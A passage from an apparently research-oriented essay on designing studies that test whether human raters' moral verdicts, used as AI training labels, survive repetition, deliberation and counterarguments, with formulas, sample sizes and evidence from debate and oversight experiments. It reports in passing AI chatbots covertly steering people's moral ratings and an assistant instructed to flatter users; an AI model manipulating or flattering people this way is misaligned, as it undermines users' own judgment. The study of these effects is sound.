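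*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) shows how an experimenter might automate the whole probe. In its experiment, people rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then received the event and the rating, with instructions to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down over about five minutes. For a rating of exactly 5, the direction was random, so no human had to decide which case to make to each person.

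Two features of that design would cause trouble in a test of raters. First, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance, so the chatbot would seem more persuasive than it is unless a comparison group had an equally long conversation without the push. Second, the chatbot was instructed to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and not to reveal which way it was pushing. Raters who knew this might well not accept the conversation as a fair way to reconsider. An experimenter can avoid this second problem by telling raters beforehand that the chatbot will argue against whatever they say.

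A new verdict at the end of the conversation also does not show that the rater has changed her mind. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* distinguishes a shift that outlasts the conversation from public compliance, in which someone changes her answer to avoid an argument but keeps her old opinion. So the experimenter should ask again two weeks later, without the chatbot. A change that lasts is unlikely to be just politeness, though people can also hold a false belief for that long.

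The more basic difficulty is that the probe now measures the system's skill at persuasion as well as the firmness of the verdict. Suppose 70% of verdicts survive one model's arguments, and a year later 55% survive its successor's. The raters may be no less settled than before. The new model's arguments may be sounder, or it may only be better at flattering people and choosing anecdotes. In debate experiments with known answers, researchers can check whether the more persuasive side is more often right, but they have no such check for the hospital question.

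To compare results over time, the experimenter has to reuse the original arguments and treat arguments from a newer model as a separate condition. This is harder with conversations, because no two raters have the same one. The experimenter can keep the model and its instructions the same and publish the transcripts, but can't read every reply before a rater does, and some replies may contain invented facts about the patient's cancer.

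A model may also argue better for one answer than for the other. If it learned in training to put patients' wishes first, it may write a moving case for B and only a dutiful one for A. More raters will then abandon A than B, and a developer who trains the next system on the remaining verdicts will pass on the first model's bias. A cautious compromise is to have several models draft cases for both answers, let human supporters of each answer pick and correct the best draft, and give the same text to every rater who starts with the same verdict. Raters then get no replies to their own reasons, but the experimenter knows which arguments each remaining verdict has withstood.

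## Designing and scoring a study with human raters

Researchers have tried most parts of a reflective stability test, but in separate experiments. Benjamin and colleagues used a placebo and brought people back weeks later, but gave them no counterarguments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 130 people read counterarguments and rated their confidence, but no comparison group answered twice without reading them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, researchers measured people's moral leanings before a conversation with an AI system, just after it, and later. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes dialogues in which a language model helps people work out how they want an AI system to act, which is one way to run a deliberation probe.

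*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest to a full design. Its 1,500 participants each considered ten decisions, such as how much money to share with another person, and said which way they were leaning before the researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with an AI system, or chat with one instructed to be more flattering. Participants made their final decisions immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether any change lasted.

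None of these experiments combined repetition, a placebo, deliberation, counterarguments and a retest weeks later. The protocol proposed below combines them for the hospital question, but nobody has yet run it as a whole.

### Fixing the claim

The developer's earlier claim about answer A could fail because of ordinary errors, even if no rater changed her mind. A better claim would cover only real reversals, where a rater's view changes and not just her recorded answer. He might predict that among adults in Germany with no medical training, fewer than 25% of verdicts really reverse within two weeks of a short period of written deliberation. He could make a second prediction about counterarguments.

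Because the estimate will be uncertain, the claim should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lies below 25%.

Raters judge ten invented medical cases, including the hospital question. Another case might be whether a doctor should agree to a family's request to hide a terminal diagnosis from an elderly parent. Each case comes with a fact sheet and two answers that differ on a point no fact can settle.

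Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter publishes the claim, the pass mark, all the texts, the scoring formula and the rules for excluding raters. He also names one main comparison, because with several groups and ten questions he could probably find some impressive difference by chance.

### The first verdicts

A rater reads the fact sheet, chooses A or B, rates her confidence from 1 to 5, and gives her main reason in a sentence. Experimenters should record confidence because participants in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* were more likely to reverse a judgment if they had been less sure of it or had found it harder to make. The reason helps the experimenter interpret a reversal. If a rater chose A because it was more detailed and later switches to B, she may have corrected a lapse. If she chose A because early treatment saves lives, she has probably changed how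 she weighs the considerations.

The rater also says whether the other answer would be acceptable, because a rater who finds both A and B acceptable may switch between them without having changed her view. This question draws on *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes making a rater pick one option from letting her mark every option she finds reasonable. The paper compared five AI models as substitutes for human raters of toxic comments. The model that looked best by the usual single-choice methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

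A few extra pairs contain the same answer twice, to catch raters who aren't reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave 46 of 48 such pairs the highest possible similarity score. Passing this check shows that a rater is paying attention, but not that she has a settled view.

### Four groups and two sessions

After the raters give their first verdicts, the experimenter randomly assigns them to four groups. Each rater stays in the same group for all ten cases, because someone who has just read a counterargument may start arguing with herself about the next case.

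| Group | What happens before the second verdict |
|---|---|
| Repetition | She does an unrelated reading task, then answers the same question again. |
| Placebo | She reads background that favours neither answer, and the experimenter invites her to revise her verdict. |
| Deliberation | She spends five minutes writing down reasons on both sides, and he invites her to revise. |
| Counterargument | She reads the best case for the other answer and restates it in her own words, and he invites her to revise. |

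All four tasks take the same time, so that no group remembers its first answers better than another. If the placebo group reverses more often than the repetition group, the invitation itself is changing answers, and the experimenter should report that excess separately.

Using a chatbot to guide the deliberation could easily change what the study tests. The ordinary AI system in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment raised 63% more arguments for the side a person was already leaning towards than against it. A persistent chatbot may instead make people more doubtful. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomised trial of an AI system that guided people's reflection and asked again when they hesitated. The participants who received the most requests ended up the most doubtful about their plans. The requests may have caused the doubt, but people who were already doubtful would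 also have hesitated more and so received more requests. Printed prompts that are the same for everyone avoid both problems.

Each rater gives her second verdict straight after the task and a third two weeks later, with the two answers in swapped positions. The experimenter needs both because an immediate verdict can't show how much of a shift will last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, people who had talked to an AI system that favoured moral rules had lost part of their shift towards rules by the last measurement, while those who had talked to one that favoured the best overall outcome showed no clear loss.

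After the third verdict, raters in the deliberation group read the counterarguments, and raters in the counterargument group write down their reasons. Both groups then judge the cases one last time, which tests for path dependence.

### From survival to real reversals

The numbers in this part are invented, except the 68% agreement rate, which matches the small retest of AI answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Suppose that 68% of verdicts in the repetition group are unchanged after two weeks, compared with 60% in the deliberation group. The 40% of verdicts that changed in the deliberation group can't all be attributed to deliberation, because 32% changed without it.

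But the difference of eight percentage points is also wrong, because noise hides some real reversals. A rater who has moved from A to B may choose A again by mistake and so look as if she never moved.

Let a be the agreement rate under repetition, S the survival rate after the probe, and r the share of verdicts for which the rater's view really changed. If her view is the same, her two answers match with probability a. If it has changed, they match only if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 1 − a. So

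S = (1 − r)a + r(1 − a),

and therefore

r = (a − S) / (2a − 1).

With a = 0.68 and S = 0.60, r = 0.08/0.36, or about 0.22. Of 100 raters, then, 78 keep their view and about 53 of them give matching answers, while 22 change their view and about 7 of them give matching answers anyway. The total is 60 of 100, which agrees with S.

The same eight-point gap implies fewer real reversals when people answer more consistently. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people repeat their choices between gambles about 75% to 85% of the time. The gap would imply that 16% of views changed if a = 0.75, and 11% if a = 0.85. If a = 0.50, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, because people who answer at random have no view to reverse.

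### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula assumes that each rater has a definite view each time she answers, and that her errors are independent of one another and equally common on both occasions. It also treats all of the repetition group's reversals as noise, although some of those raters may have changed their minds over two weeks.

Psychologists who study gambles have a way to separate errors from true changes in preference. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) describe an approach in which people answer each question at least twice in every session, scattered among many similar questions. The approach treats a reversal within a brief session as an error, but allows true preferences to change between sessions. Earlier tests by Birnbaum found fewer reversals between sessions closer together in time, which suggests that preferences drift. This approach suits dozens of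 short comparisons, such as choices between kidney patients, but not ten memorable medical cases, because a rater would recall what she said half an hour before.

Deliberation may also make raters more careful, so that they misreport their own views less often. Suppose it halves the error rate from 0.20 to 0.10. A rater whose view hasn't changed now gives matching answers with probability

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74.

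This figure has to replace a in the formula, which gives r = (0.74 − 0.60)/0.48, or about 0.29. The uncorrected estimate of 0.22 was too low because greater care had kept some answers the same, which hid part of the real change. If survival after deliberation were 72%, the uncorrected formula would give an impossible −11% real reversals, while the corrected one would give 4%.

Comparing the second and third verdicts gives a rough check on whether the error rate fell. If the deliberation group's two verdicts match 82% of the time, that suggests an error rate of 0.10. But the check works only if raters stay as careful over the two weeks and their new views don't fade.

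The counterargument group needs a different correction. With an error rate of 0.20, one rater in five misreports her view at the start, and the experimenter then hands her an argument for what she already believes. Such a rater has no real view for the argument to overturn. If e is the error rate and only the other raters can change their minds, then

r = (a − S) / ((1 − e)(1 − 2e)).

With the same 68% and 60%, the argument changed the minds of about 17% of the raters whose views it actually opposed, whereas the first formula gives 22%.

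### Reversals that seem to last

A rater who switches from A to B after the counterargument and still chooses B two weeks later may have been lastingly persuaded, or she may have preferred B from the start and chosen A by mistake. If each verdict has an error rate of 0.20 and no rater's preference changes, 32% of raters would reverse at the second verdict, and half of those would give their new answer again at the third.

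*On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) describes a similar problem that psychologists overlooked for about five decades. In a typical experiment, people ranked household objects, chose between two they had ranked close together, and then ranked everything again. The chosen object tended to rise, and researchers inferred that choosing it had made people like it more. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that this would happen even if nobody's tastes changed, because the choice gives extra information about what a person liked all along. They added a control group who ranked the objects twice before choosing. The group that chose between the two rankings showed only a slightly larger shift than the control group, which was weak support for the original theory.

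The repetition group serves the same purpose here because it also gives three verdicts. The experimenter should compare the share of lasting reversals in each group and attribute to the counterargument only the excess over the repetition group's share.

### How many verdicts

Suppose he wants to distinguish a reversal rate of 32% under repetition from 40% after a probe. He accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.32, p₂ = 0.40 and their average p = 0.36, the number of verdicts he needs in each group is

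n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

or about 560.

This calculation treats every verdict as independent, but verdicts from one rater resemble each other because some people change their answers more readily than others. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (each rater always does the same thing). With m verdicts per rater and a correlation of ρ, the experimenter must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten verdicts per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 820 verdicts, or 82 raters.

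A correlation of 0.05 may be too low. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, the correlation was 0.227 across two dilemmas, so 260 judgments carried about as much information as 212 independent ones. If the correlation were also 0.227 with ten verdicts per rater, each group would need about 1,700 verdicts from 170 raters. A pilot study would help the experimenter estimate the correlation.

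Even a study of the right size measures r only roughly. With the invented results of 68% and 60%, the 95% interval for r runs from about 10% to 35%. The developer's claim would fail because the interval extends above his limit of 25%, even though the estimate of 22% is below it. He would need about four times as many verdicts to halve the interval's width.

These results also combine all ten cases. Each group would give only 82 verdicts on the hospital question, which is far too few to tell 32% from 40%. If the developer cares mainly about that question, he would need to recruit about 560 people per group and ask them nothing else. They would then have time for the full twenty minutes of writing he originally proposed.

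### Dropout, fatigue and cost

People drop out of long studies. Only 29 of the 82 people Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their larger experiment made all 600 choices over ten sessions. Two sessions are less demanding, and most of the students Benjamin and colleagues invited back returned. But dropout can still distort the result, for example if raters who resent being argued with don't come back. The experimenter should calculate the survival rate twice, first assuming that every missing verdict reversed and then that every one survived. If 20% of raters are missing and 60% of the remaining verdicts survive, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, so it is worth paying a generous bonus for the second session.

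Tired raters may keep their answers because that is easiest, or click carelessly and reverse them. Showing the cases in random order prevents fatigue from always affecting the same ones, and comparing early cases with late ones shows how serious the effect is.

Practice can also change how much an aid helps raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with various kinds of AI help. Showing them search results and evidence made them more accurate at first, but stopped helping as they got better at the task. An experimenter should therefore run all the groups at the same time, with different people in each, rather than run the repetition group in spring and bring the same raters back for counterarguments in autumn.

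Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. A medical case with a fact sheet and a probe takes much longer, so ten cases might fill a first session of 90 minutes. The retest would take half an hour, and the extra probe at the end would take two of the groups another hour. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants $14 an hour. At that rate, with four-fifths of raters returning, pay would total about $13,000 if the correlation is 0.05 and about $28,000 if it is 0.227. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, estimates a similar amount, $9,000 to $11,250, for a proposed experiment on group deliberation in which 750 people each take part for an hour. Neither study's estimate includes the people who write and check the texts.

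No developer would run the full protocol on every verdict they collect, but they could run it on a sample of contested questions. They could also repeat a few questions routinely, since Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions can reveal something about data quality.

### Reporting by direction and by person

For every case and group, the report should give four counts: raters who kept A, raters who kept B, raters who moved from A to B, and raters who moved from B to A. A single survival rate would not show whether raters shifted towards one answer.

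An average also hides differences between people. Among the 52 participants whom Boerstler and colleagues analysed, some always gave the same answer to a disputed choice, while others split their answers evenly. Only five never changed their answer to any of the six repeated choices. A study should therefore report how many raters kept all ten verdicts, how many kept nine, and so on. But dismissing a rater for a low count would be unfair, because someone with a 68% chance of repeating each verdict could easily keep anywhere from five to nine.

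Agreement between raters is harder to interpret once they have all read the same text. In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve trainee annotators labelled remarks from discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing a reference version. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The researchers warn that the 92.3% measures how people responded to the reference, not how reliably they would label remarks on their own. Likewise, if most raters choose B after reading the same argument for B, the developer can't present this as independent agreement.

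Researchers also shouldn't rely on a rise in confidence, because people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became more confident in their decisions after talking to the AI system, whether or not the decision had a correct answer.

### What to do with the labels

In training data, a verdict becomes a label that marks which answer the AI system should prefer. The study's results can help a developer decide how to treat labels on similar questions.

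| Result | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Raters agree with themselves, and few really reverse | Keep the label. |
| Raters often contradict themselves, but the probes add little | Give each verdict less weight and collect more of them. |
| Many raters reverse in the same direction | Escalate the question to people who can examine the argument. |
| Many raters reverse in both directions | Mark the label as unsettled and record both answers. |

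The simplest way to down-weight a label is to soften it. If a verdict for A has a 20% chance of misreporting the rater's view, the developer can train the model to predict an 80% probability, instead of 100%, that the rater prefers A.

The error rate also limits how high a model can score on evaluation data. If raters misreport their views 20% of the time, a model that predicted every view correctly would match only 80% of their verdicts. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences. Participants repeated their strong preferences 73.9% of the time, which implies a maximum score of about 85%. The model may therefore be 12 points below the maximum rather than 27, though this maximum is estimated from only 46 repeated comparisons.

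Escalation works best when someone can show that the second opinion is better. Jain and colleagues let an AI system rate the sentences it was confident about and sent the other 280 to people. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI system alone to 89.3%, because the people's majority verdicts were right on 71.3% of the sentences sent to them, compared with 60.5% for the AI system. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers. If a developer escalates the hospital question to a panel of geneticists and carriers, the panel can catch factual mistakes and explain considerations that raters missed, but the developer can't measure whether its final verdict is more accurate.

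Marking a label as unsettled is different from treating it as noisy. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements between people who had compared AI answers. Most arose because the task left something open or because people liked different styles of response, not because of random mistakes. Yet standard training treats disagreement as noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that this training rewards a model as much for a decisive choice when raters were split as when they agreed, and argues for keeping finer-grained labels, including ties. An unsettled label on the hospital question could teach an AI system to give the doctor the case for each side and say that people disagree.

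### The danger of discarding hard questions

A developer may prefer to drop unstable labels, and some evidence favours this. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), training on only the preference pairs that the researchers classed as robust gave better results than training on all of them. But *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that leaving out the 90% of pairs whose answers were closest in quality made a model much worse at following instructions, and the researchers conclude that keeping some of the harder pairs helps. Neither team selected pairs by asking people to reconsider, and Ghafouri and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering by consistency improves models.

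Such benchmarks may also fail to detect the damage. A study might collect 800 verdicts on easy questions and 200 on hard ones. If 95% of the verdicts on each easy question and 60% of those on each hard question survive reflection, dropping every reversed verdict leaves 760 easy and 120 hard, and the hard share falls from 20% to 14%. If the developer instead drops every question with a survival rate below 75%, no hard questions remain. The developer's model may then score better because the questions on which it would have done worst are gone.

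Researchers already filter data in this way. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when AI systems should apply a user's stored preferences, had three people label each example and kept only those on which all three agreed. This removed cases such as an unusual formatting style that some people found readable and others thought unsuitable for formal writing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments. Both studies filtered to get clear labels, which is understandable, but their results provide little evidence about the cases they left out.

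Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult choices also reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A developer who learns only that raters would tell a patient about a curable cancer and would not tell the patient's employer still doesn't know whether they would mention a risk the patient never asked about. The developer can lose less of this information by keeping every contested question in the data, labeled as unsettled, and reporting the model's results on those questions separately.

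## Trying the test on questions with known answers

A developer who keeps the labels that survive probing and gives the rest less weight is assuming that surviving verdicts are more often right. He can't check this on the hospital question, but he can check it on questions whose answers he knows. He gives those questions to similar raters, uses the same probes, and counts how many right and wrong first verdicts survive. Like sandwiching, this needs an answer key, but here he uses the key to grade the probe.

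### From a survival rate to a chance of being right

Suppose 60 of 100 first verdicts are correct. If 80% of the correct verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones survive a counterargument, 48 correct and 20 wrong verdicts remain, so a surviving verdict has a 48/68, or about 0.71, probability of being correct. If 80% of the wrong verdicts survive instead, 48 correct and 32 wrong ones remain, and the probability is 0.60, the same as before the counterargument.

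In general, let p be the share of first verdicts that are correct, and let s₁ and s₀ be the survival rates of correct and wrong verdicts. Then

P(correct, given survival) = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀).

The result depends on p and on the ratio s₁/s₀, which is 1.6 in the first case and 1 in the second. We can't infer this ratio from the overall survival rate. In the first case 68% of all verdicts survive, but the overall rate would also be 68% if correct and wrong verdicts each survived at that rate.

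Even with a good ratio, a verdict that survives a probe may still be more likely wrong than right. If only 30% of first verdicts are correct, a ratio of 1.6 raises the probability that a surviving verdict is correct to only 0.41. Starting from 60%, surviving three probes with that ratio would raise the probability to 0.86 if the probes' effects were independent. If the same raters keep their verdicts every time, the second and third probes add almost no evidence.

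It is also unclear whether the developer should discard verdicts that reverse. When there are only two possible answers, a wrong verdict that reverses becomes right. In the first case, 20 wrong verdicts turn right and 12 right ones turn wrong, so the final verdicts of all 100 raters are 68% correct. Keeping only the verdicts that did not reverse would raise accuracy by three percentage points but discard a third of his data.

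Noise complicates the comparison. In the earlier example, most of the 100 raters favoured A, and when the experimenter simply asked again, 89% of A verdicts survived but only 50% of B verdicts did. If A is correct, survival looks like an excellent guide to the truth, even though nobody has reconsidered anything. If B is correct, wrong verdicts survive far more often than right ones. In both cases, survival only indicates which answer is popular. The experimenter therefore needs a repetition group here too, along with some questions that most people get wrong.

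He also needs enough wrong verdicts to study. By the sample-size formula used for the hospital study, he would need about 290 correct and 290 wrong first verdicts to distinguish a survival rate of 80% from one of 70%. On questions that 90% of raters get right, he would have to collect about 2,900 verdicts to find 290 wrong ones. He would need far fewer verdicts on questions that about half of raters get right.

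### Two debaters or one advocate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded people's verdicts before and after they heard arguments about questions with known answers. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a question about one of ten scientific or technological developments. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest.

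Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. In one experiment, 92 participants then read a three-round debate in which one AI system defended each statement. In another, 80 participants questioned a single AI system that the researchers had assigned to defend either the true or the false statement. Everyone then chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. After the single advocate it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is a difference of two people. The published percentages imply these counts:

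| | Right at first | Of these, switched | Wrong at first | Of these, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| One advocate | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

Noise can't easily explain why 19 people corrected themselves after the debate and only four switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it could explain the nearly even results for the single advocate.

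Right verdicts survived the debate about 1.4 times as often as wrong ones (the ratio s₁/s₀). Yet only 34 of the 69 surviving verdicts were right (49%), compared with 19 of the 23 that had reversed (83%), because most people had started with the wrong answer and the debate gave them information they lacked. A developer who kept only the stable verdicts would have discarded the more accurate group. After the single advocate, half of the 46 surviving verdicts were right.

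These figures probably overstate how much the debate helped. Participants in the other four experiments began with 50% to 52% of answers right, so this group's 41% may have been partly bad luck, and some of the rise may be a return to normal. The gap between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.75%, could also be due to chance. Participants in two further experiments also read a debate and gave a new verdict before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 25 of the 157 people who were right at first switched (16%), as did 58 of the 167 who were wrong (35%). Of the verdicts that survived, 55% were right, compared with 48% of first verdicts. The ratio falls to about 1.3, which would raise a starting probability from 0.60 to 0.66.

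The single advocate also differed from the counterargument in the hospital study because the researchers fixed the advocate's side in advance. Some people therefore heard a case against their verdict and others heard a case for it, and the published results combine the two groups. A validation study for the hospital protocol would have to report them separately.

The results for confidence were mixed. Among people who read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But average confidence rose more after the single advocate (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after the debate (from 58 to 68).

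Carro and colleagues asked people for their new verdict immediately after the debate and did not ask again. So nobody knows whether the people who corrected themselves would still have been right two weeks later, or whether the corrections would have faded faster than the mistakes.

### When judges talk to each other

In one of those further experiments, 127 people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The answers people kept after the discussion were about as likely to be right as the answers people held before it.

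The researchers also ran panels of AI judges, instructing each to start from either a true or a false belief about the general topic. When all the judges were copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched answers more often if they started from the true belief. In panels of three, 25.8% of outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where the figures were 18.7% and 25.8% in panels of three, and 11.1% and 27.8% in panels of seven.

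The difference in the uniform panels of three could be chance, and the human groups showed no similar difference. The judges with false beliefs may also just have followed their instructions more stubbornly. Still, experimenters who use group discussion as a probe should record whether each rater was in the majority. Otherwise they may think a verdict survived because of good reasons when it survived because other raters agreed with it.

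### Research with an AI system's answer in view

More time and information don't always help people find mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge difficult questions with the help of an AI model that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. They answered alone, then chatted with the model and answered again, which typically took about seven minutes per question. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, though they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Half the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no detectable difference overall, but it made them more accurate on the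 questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model had given arguments for the correct answer during the chat. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. They succeeded because the model's mistakes were visible in its replies, but the researchers point out that a more capable model might make mistakes without contradicting itself.

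The second study resembles a generous deliberation probe. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave a probability, read the model's answer, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. Overall, they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But even when it was wrong, they were more confident in it after researching than after just reading it. This happened even among people who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

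Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who verified one of the model's claims may have taken that as support for its conclusion. Participants ended up 73% to 74% accurate, no better than ten people who had researched the questions without seeing an AI answer. Two of those ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants, though two others did very badly. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI answers made people less accurate.

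A rater who spends twenty minutes reconsidering her verdict on the patient could likewise become surer of it whether or not it is right. That risk is a reason to have her write down arguments on both sides, as the hospital protocol does, and to test that instruction on questions with known answers before relying on it.

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI system's work help people check its factual claims. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on sentences the AI system was unsure about. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw the system's search results and quoted evidence, but not its conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the system had judged correctly, and did no detectable harm on those it had misjudged (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

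When raters also saw the system's reasoning and ratings, their accuracy reached 84% to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but fell below their unassisted accuracy on the sentences it had misjudged. Showing them two opposing AI analyses of each sentence neither helped nor hurt much, perhaps because there was so much to read. Paying them a bonus for accuracy also made little difference.

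These experiments provide no survival rates, because each group had different people and nobody gave a verdict before seeing the help. They do suggest that people use evidence better when it doesn't come with a conclusion attached, as it always does in a counterargument. Showing raters both sides could remedy this. It worked in the debates on scientific topics, but the other two teams' results are too mixed to assume it would work elsewhere.

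### From supersonic aircraft to the patient

Suppose the validation goes well and the ratio s₁/s₀ is 1.6 on factual questions. The developer may still be wrong to assume the same ratio for the hospital question, because the ratio may depend on features that the hospital question lacks.

In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater with the true statement could mention that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, while the opponent had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Any participant who remembered Concorde could see who was right. The cases for and against telling the patient, however, rest on the same fact sheet, and every sentence in both may be accurate. A rater who reaches the wrong verdict may therefore have no false claim or contradiction to catch.

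Another difference is how strongly people hold their beliefs. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because topics that people feel strongly about, such as politically divisive ones, often have no agreed answer to score beliefs against. Researchers therefore tend to validate probes on questions people care little about. Someone who has never thought about supersonic flight policy has no reason to resist a good argument, while someone who watched a relative die of bowel cancer may resist good and bad arguments equally.

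Probes may also work differently on different kinds of error. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that improves judges who are willing to correct their biases when someone points them out and worsens those who enjoy hearing their biases confirmed. It suggests that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability, but calls this only an intuition. If so, the same rater could be above the threshold on the history of aviation and below it on a question where she favours her own group. A probe that corrected her ignorance about aviation could then entrench her prejudice about her group.

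A method can even pass validation for a reason unrelated to reflection. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' early test of scalable oversight, they found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI assistant were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. The participants may have done well mainly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they didn't. That strategy works only if people know some things that the assistant doesn't, and it doesn't help when there is no answer for either to know.

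The experimenter can narrow the gap by choosing better test questions. The raters, the probes and the length and authorship of the arguments should match those in the hospital study. The raters' initial split between the two sides and their confidence should also be about the same as in that study. Most importantly, the fact sheet should already contain everything a rater needs, so that she can improve her answer only by thinking.

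For example, the sheet might state that one person in 1,000 carries a certain variant, and that a test detects every carrier but wrongly flags 1% of non-carriers. A man with no family history tests positive. Answer A is that he probably carries the variant, and answer B is that he probably doesn't. Of 100,000 people, 100 carriers and 999 others would test positive, so his chance of being a carrier is only about 9%, and B is correct. Many raters will choose A, and a persuasive writer can make a good case for it. This question is much closer to the hospital question than one about Concorde is, although a calculation still settles it.

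The experimenter can also ask checkable questions about the hospital case itself. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that values are too entangled with facts to separate cleanly, which is partly an advantage here. Along with her verdict, a rater can say how many carriers fall ill, whether the patient's children could have the variant, and what he agreed to when he took the test. If the probes don't correct her mistakes about these facts, there is little reason to trust them on her verdict. If they do, the experimenter has evidence that they work for this rater, with these arguments and this patient, but only on the factual part of her judgment.

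A further step is to order the test questions from plainly factual ones to ones that depend heavily on judgment but still have an answer, such as how an appeal court later ruled on a disputed case. A ratio that fell from 1.6 towards 1 along this range would be a strong warning. A steady ratio would be encouraging, but applying it to the patient would still mean extrapolating beyond the tested questions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that moral questions may already lack good reference answers, so there is no data to support that extrapolation.

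### Checks that need no answer key

Some errors can be detected even when nobody knows the correct verdict. Whether the patient is named Thomas or Mehmet can't affect whether the hospital should tell him, provided the fact sheet gives the same risk figures for both. The experimenter can give each name to a random half of the raters. Suppose 70% choose A for Thomas and 60% for Mehmet. Because the split is random, about the same share of each half would choose A on ideal reflection. Whatever that share is, at least 5% of all verdicts must differ from the raters' idealized judgments. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 360 raters per name. Each rater should see only one name per session, because a rater who saw both would guess the purpose and match her answers.

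He can then see how the probes change the gap. If the gap shrinks from ten points to four after deliberation but stays at ten in the repetition group, deliberation has removed some error from judgments about the patient himself. No factual test question can show this. If the gap grows, the probe is amplifying a bias, and a high survival rate would be a bad sign.

Varying the order of the arguments provides a similar check, and the effect of order can be large. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. This difference isn't visible in the average of 63%. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model, showed no such effect. Human raters may not resemble either model, so the experimenter has to vary the order for them too and compare the results.

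Passing these checks is weak evidence that a verdict is right, because a rater who always favours telling patients, or never does, will pass both.

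## Why a stable verdict can be wrong, and an unstable one right

Suppose a rater chooses A, telling the patient about his cancer risk. She still chooses A two weeks later, when the question is reworded, after writing down her reasons, and after reading the best case for B. The developer can interpret this in three ways. He may think that surviving these probes makes A correct, because there is nothing more to being correct on a question like this. He may think that surviving them is evidence that A is correct. Or he may set correctness aside and think only that it is fair to act on a verdict the rater still stands by.

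These readings come apart when a second rater keeps B just as firmly:

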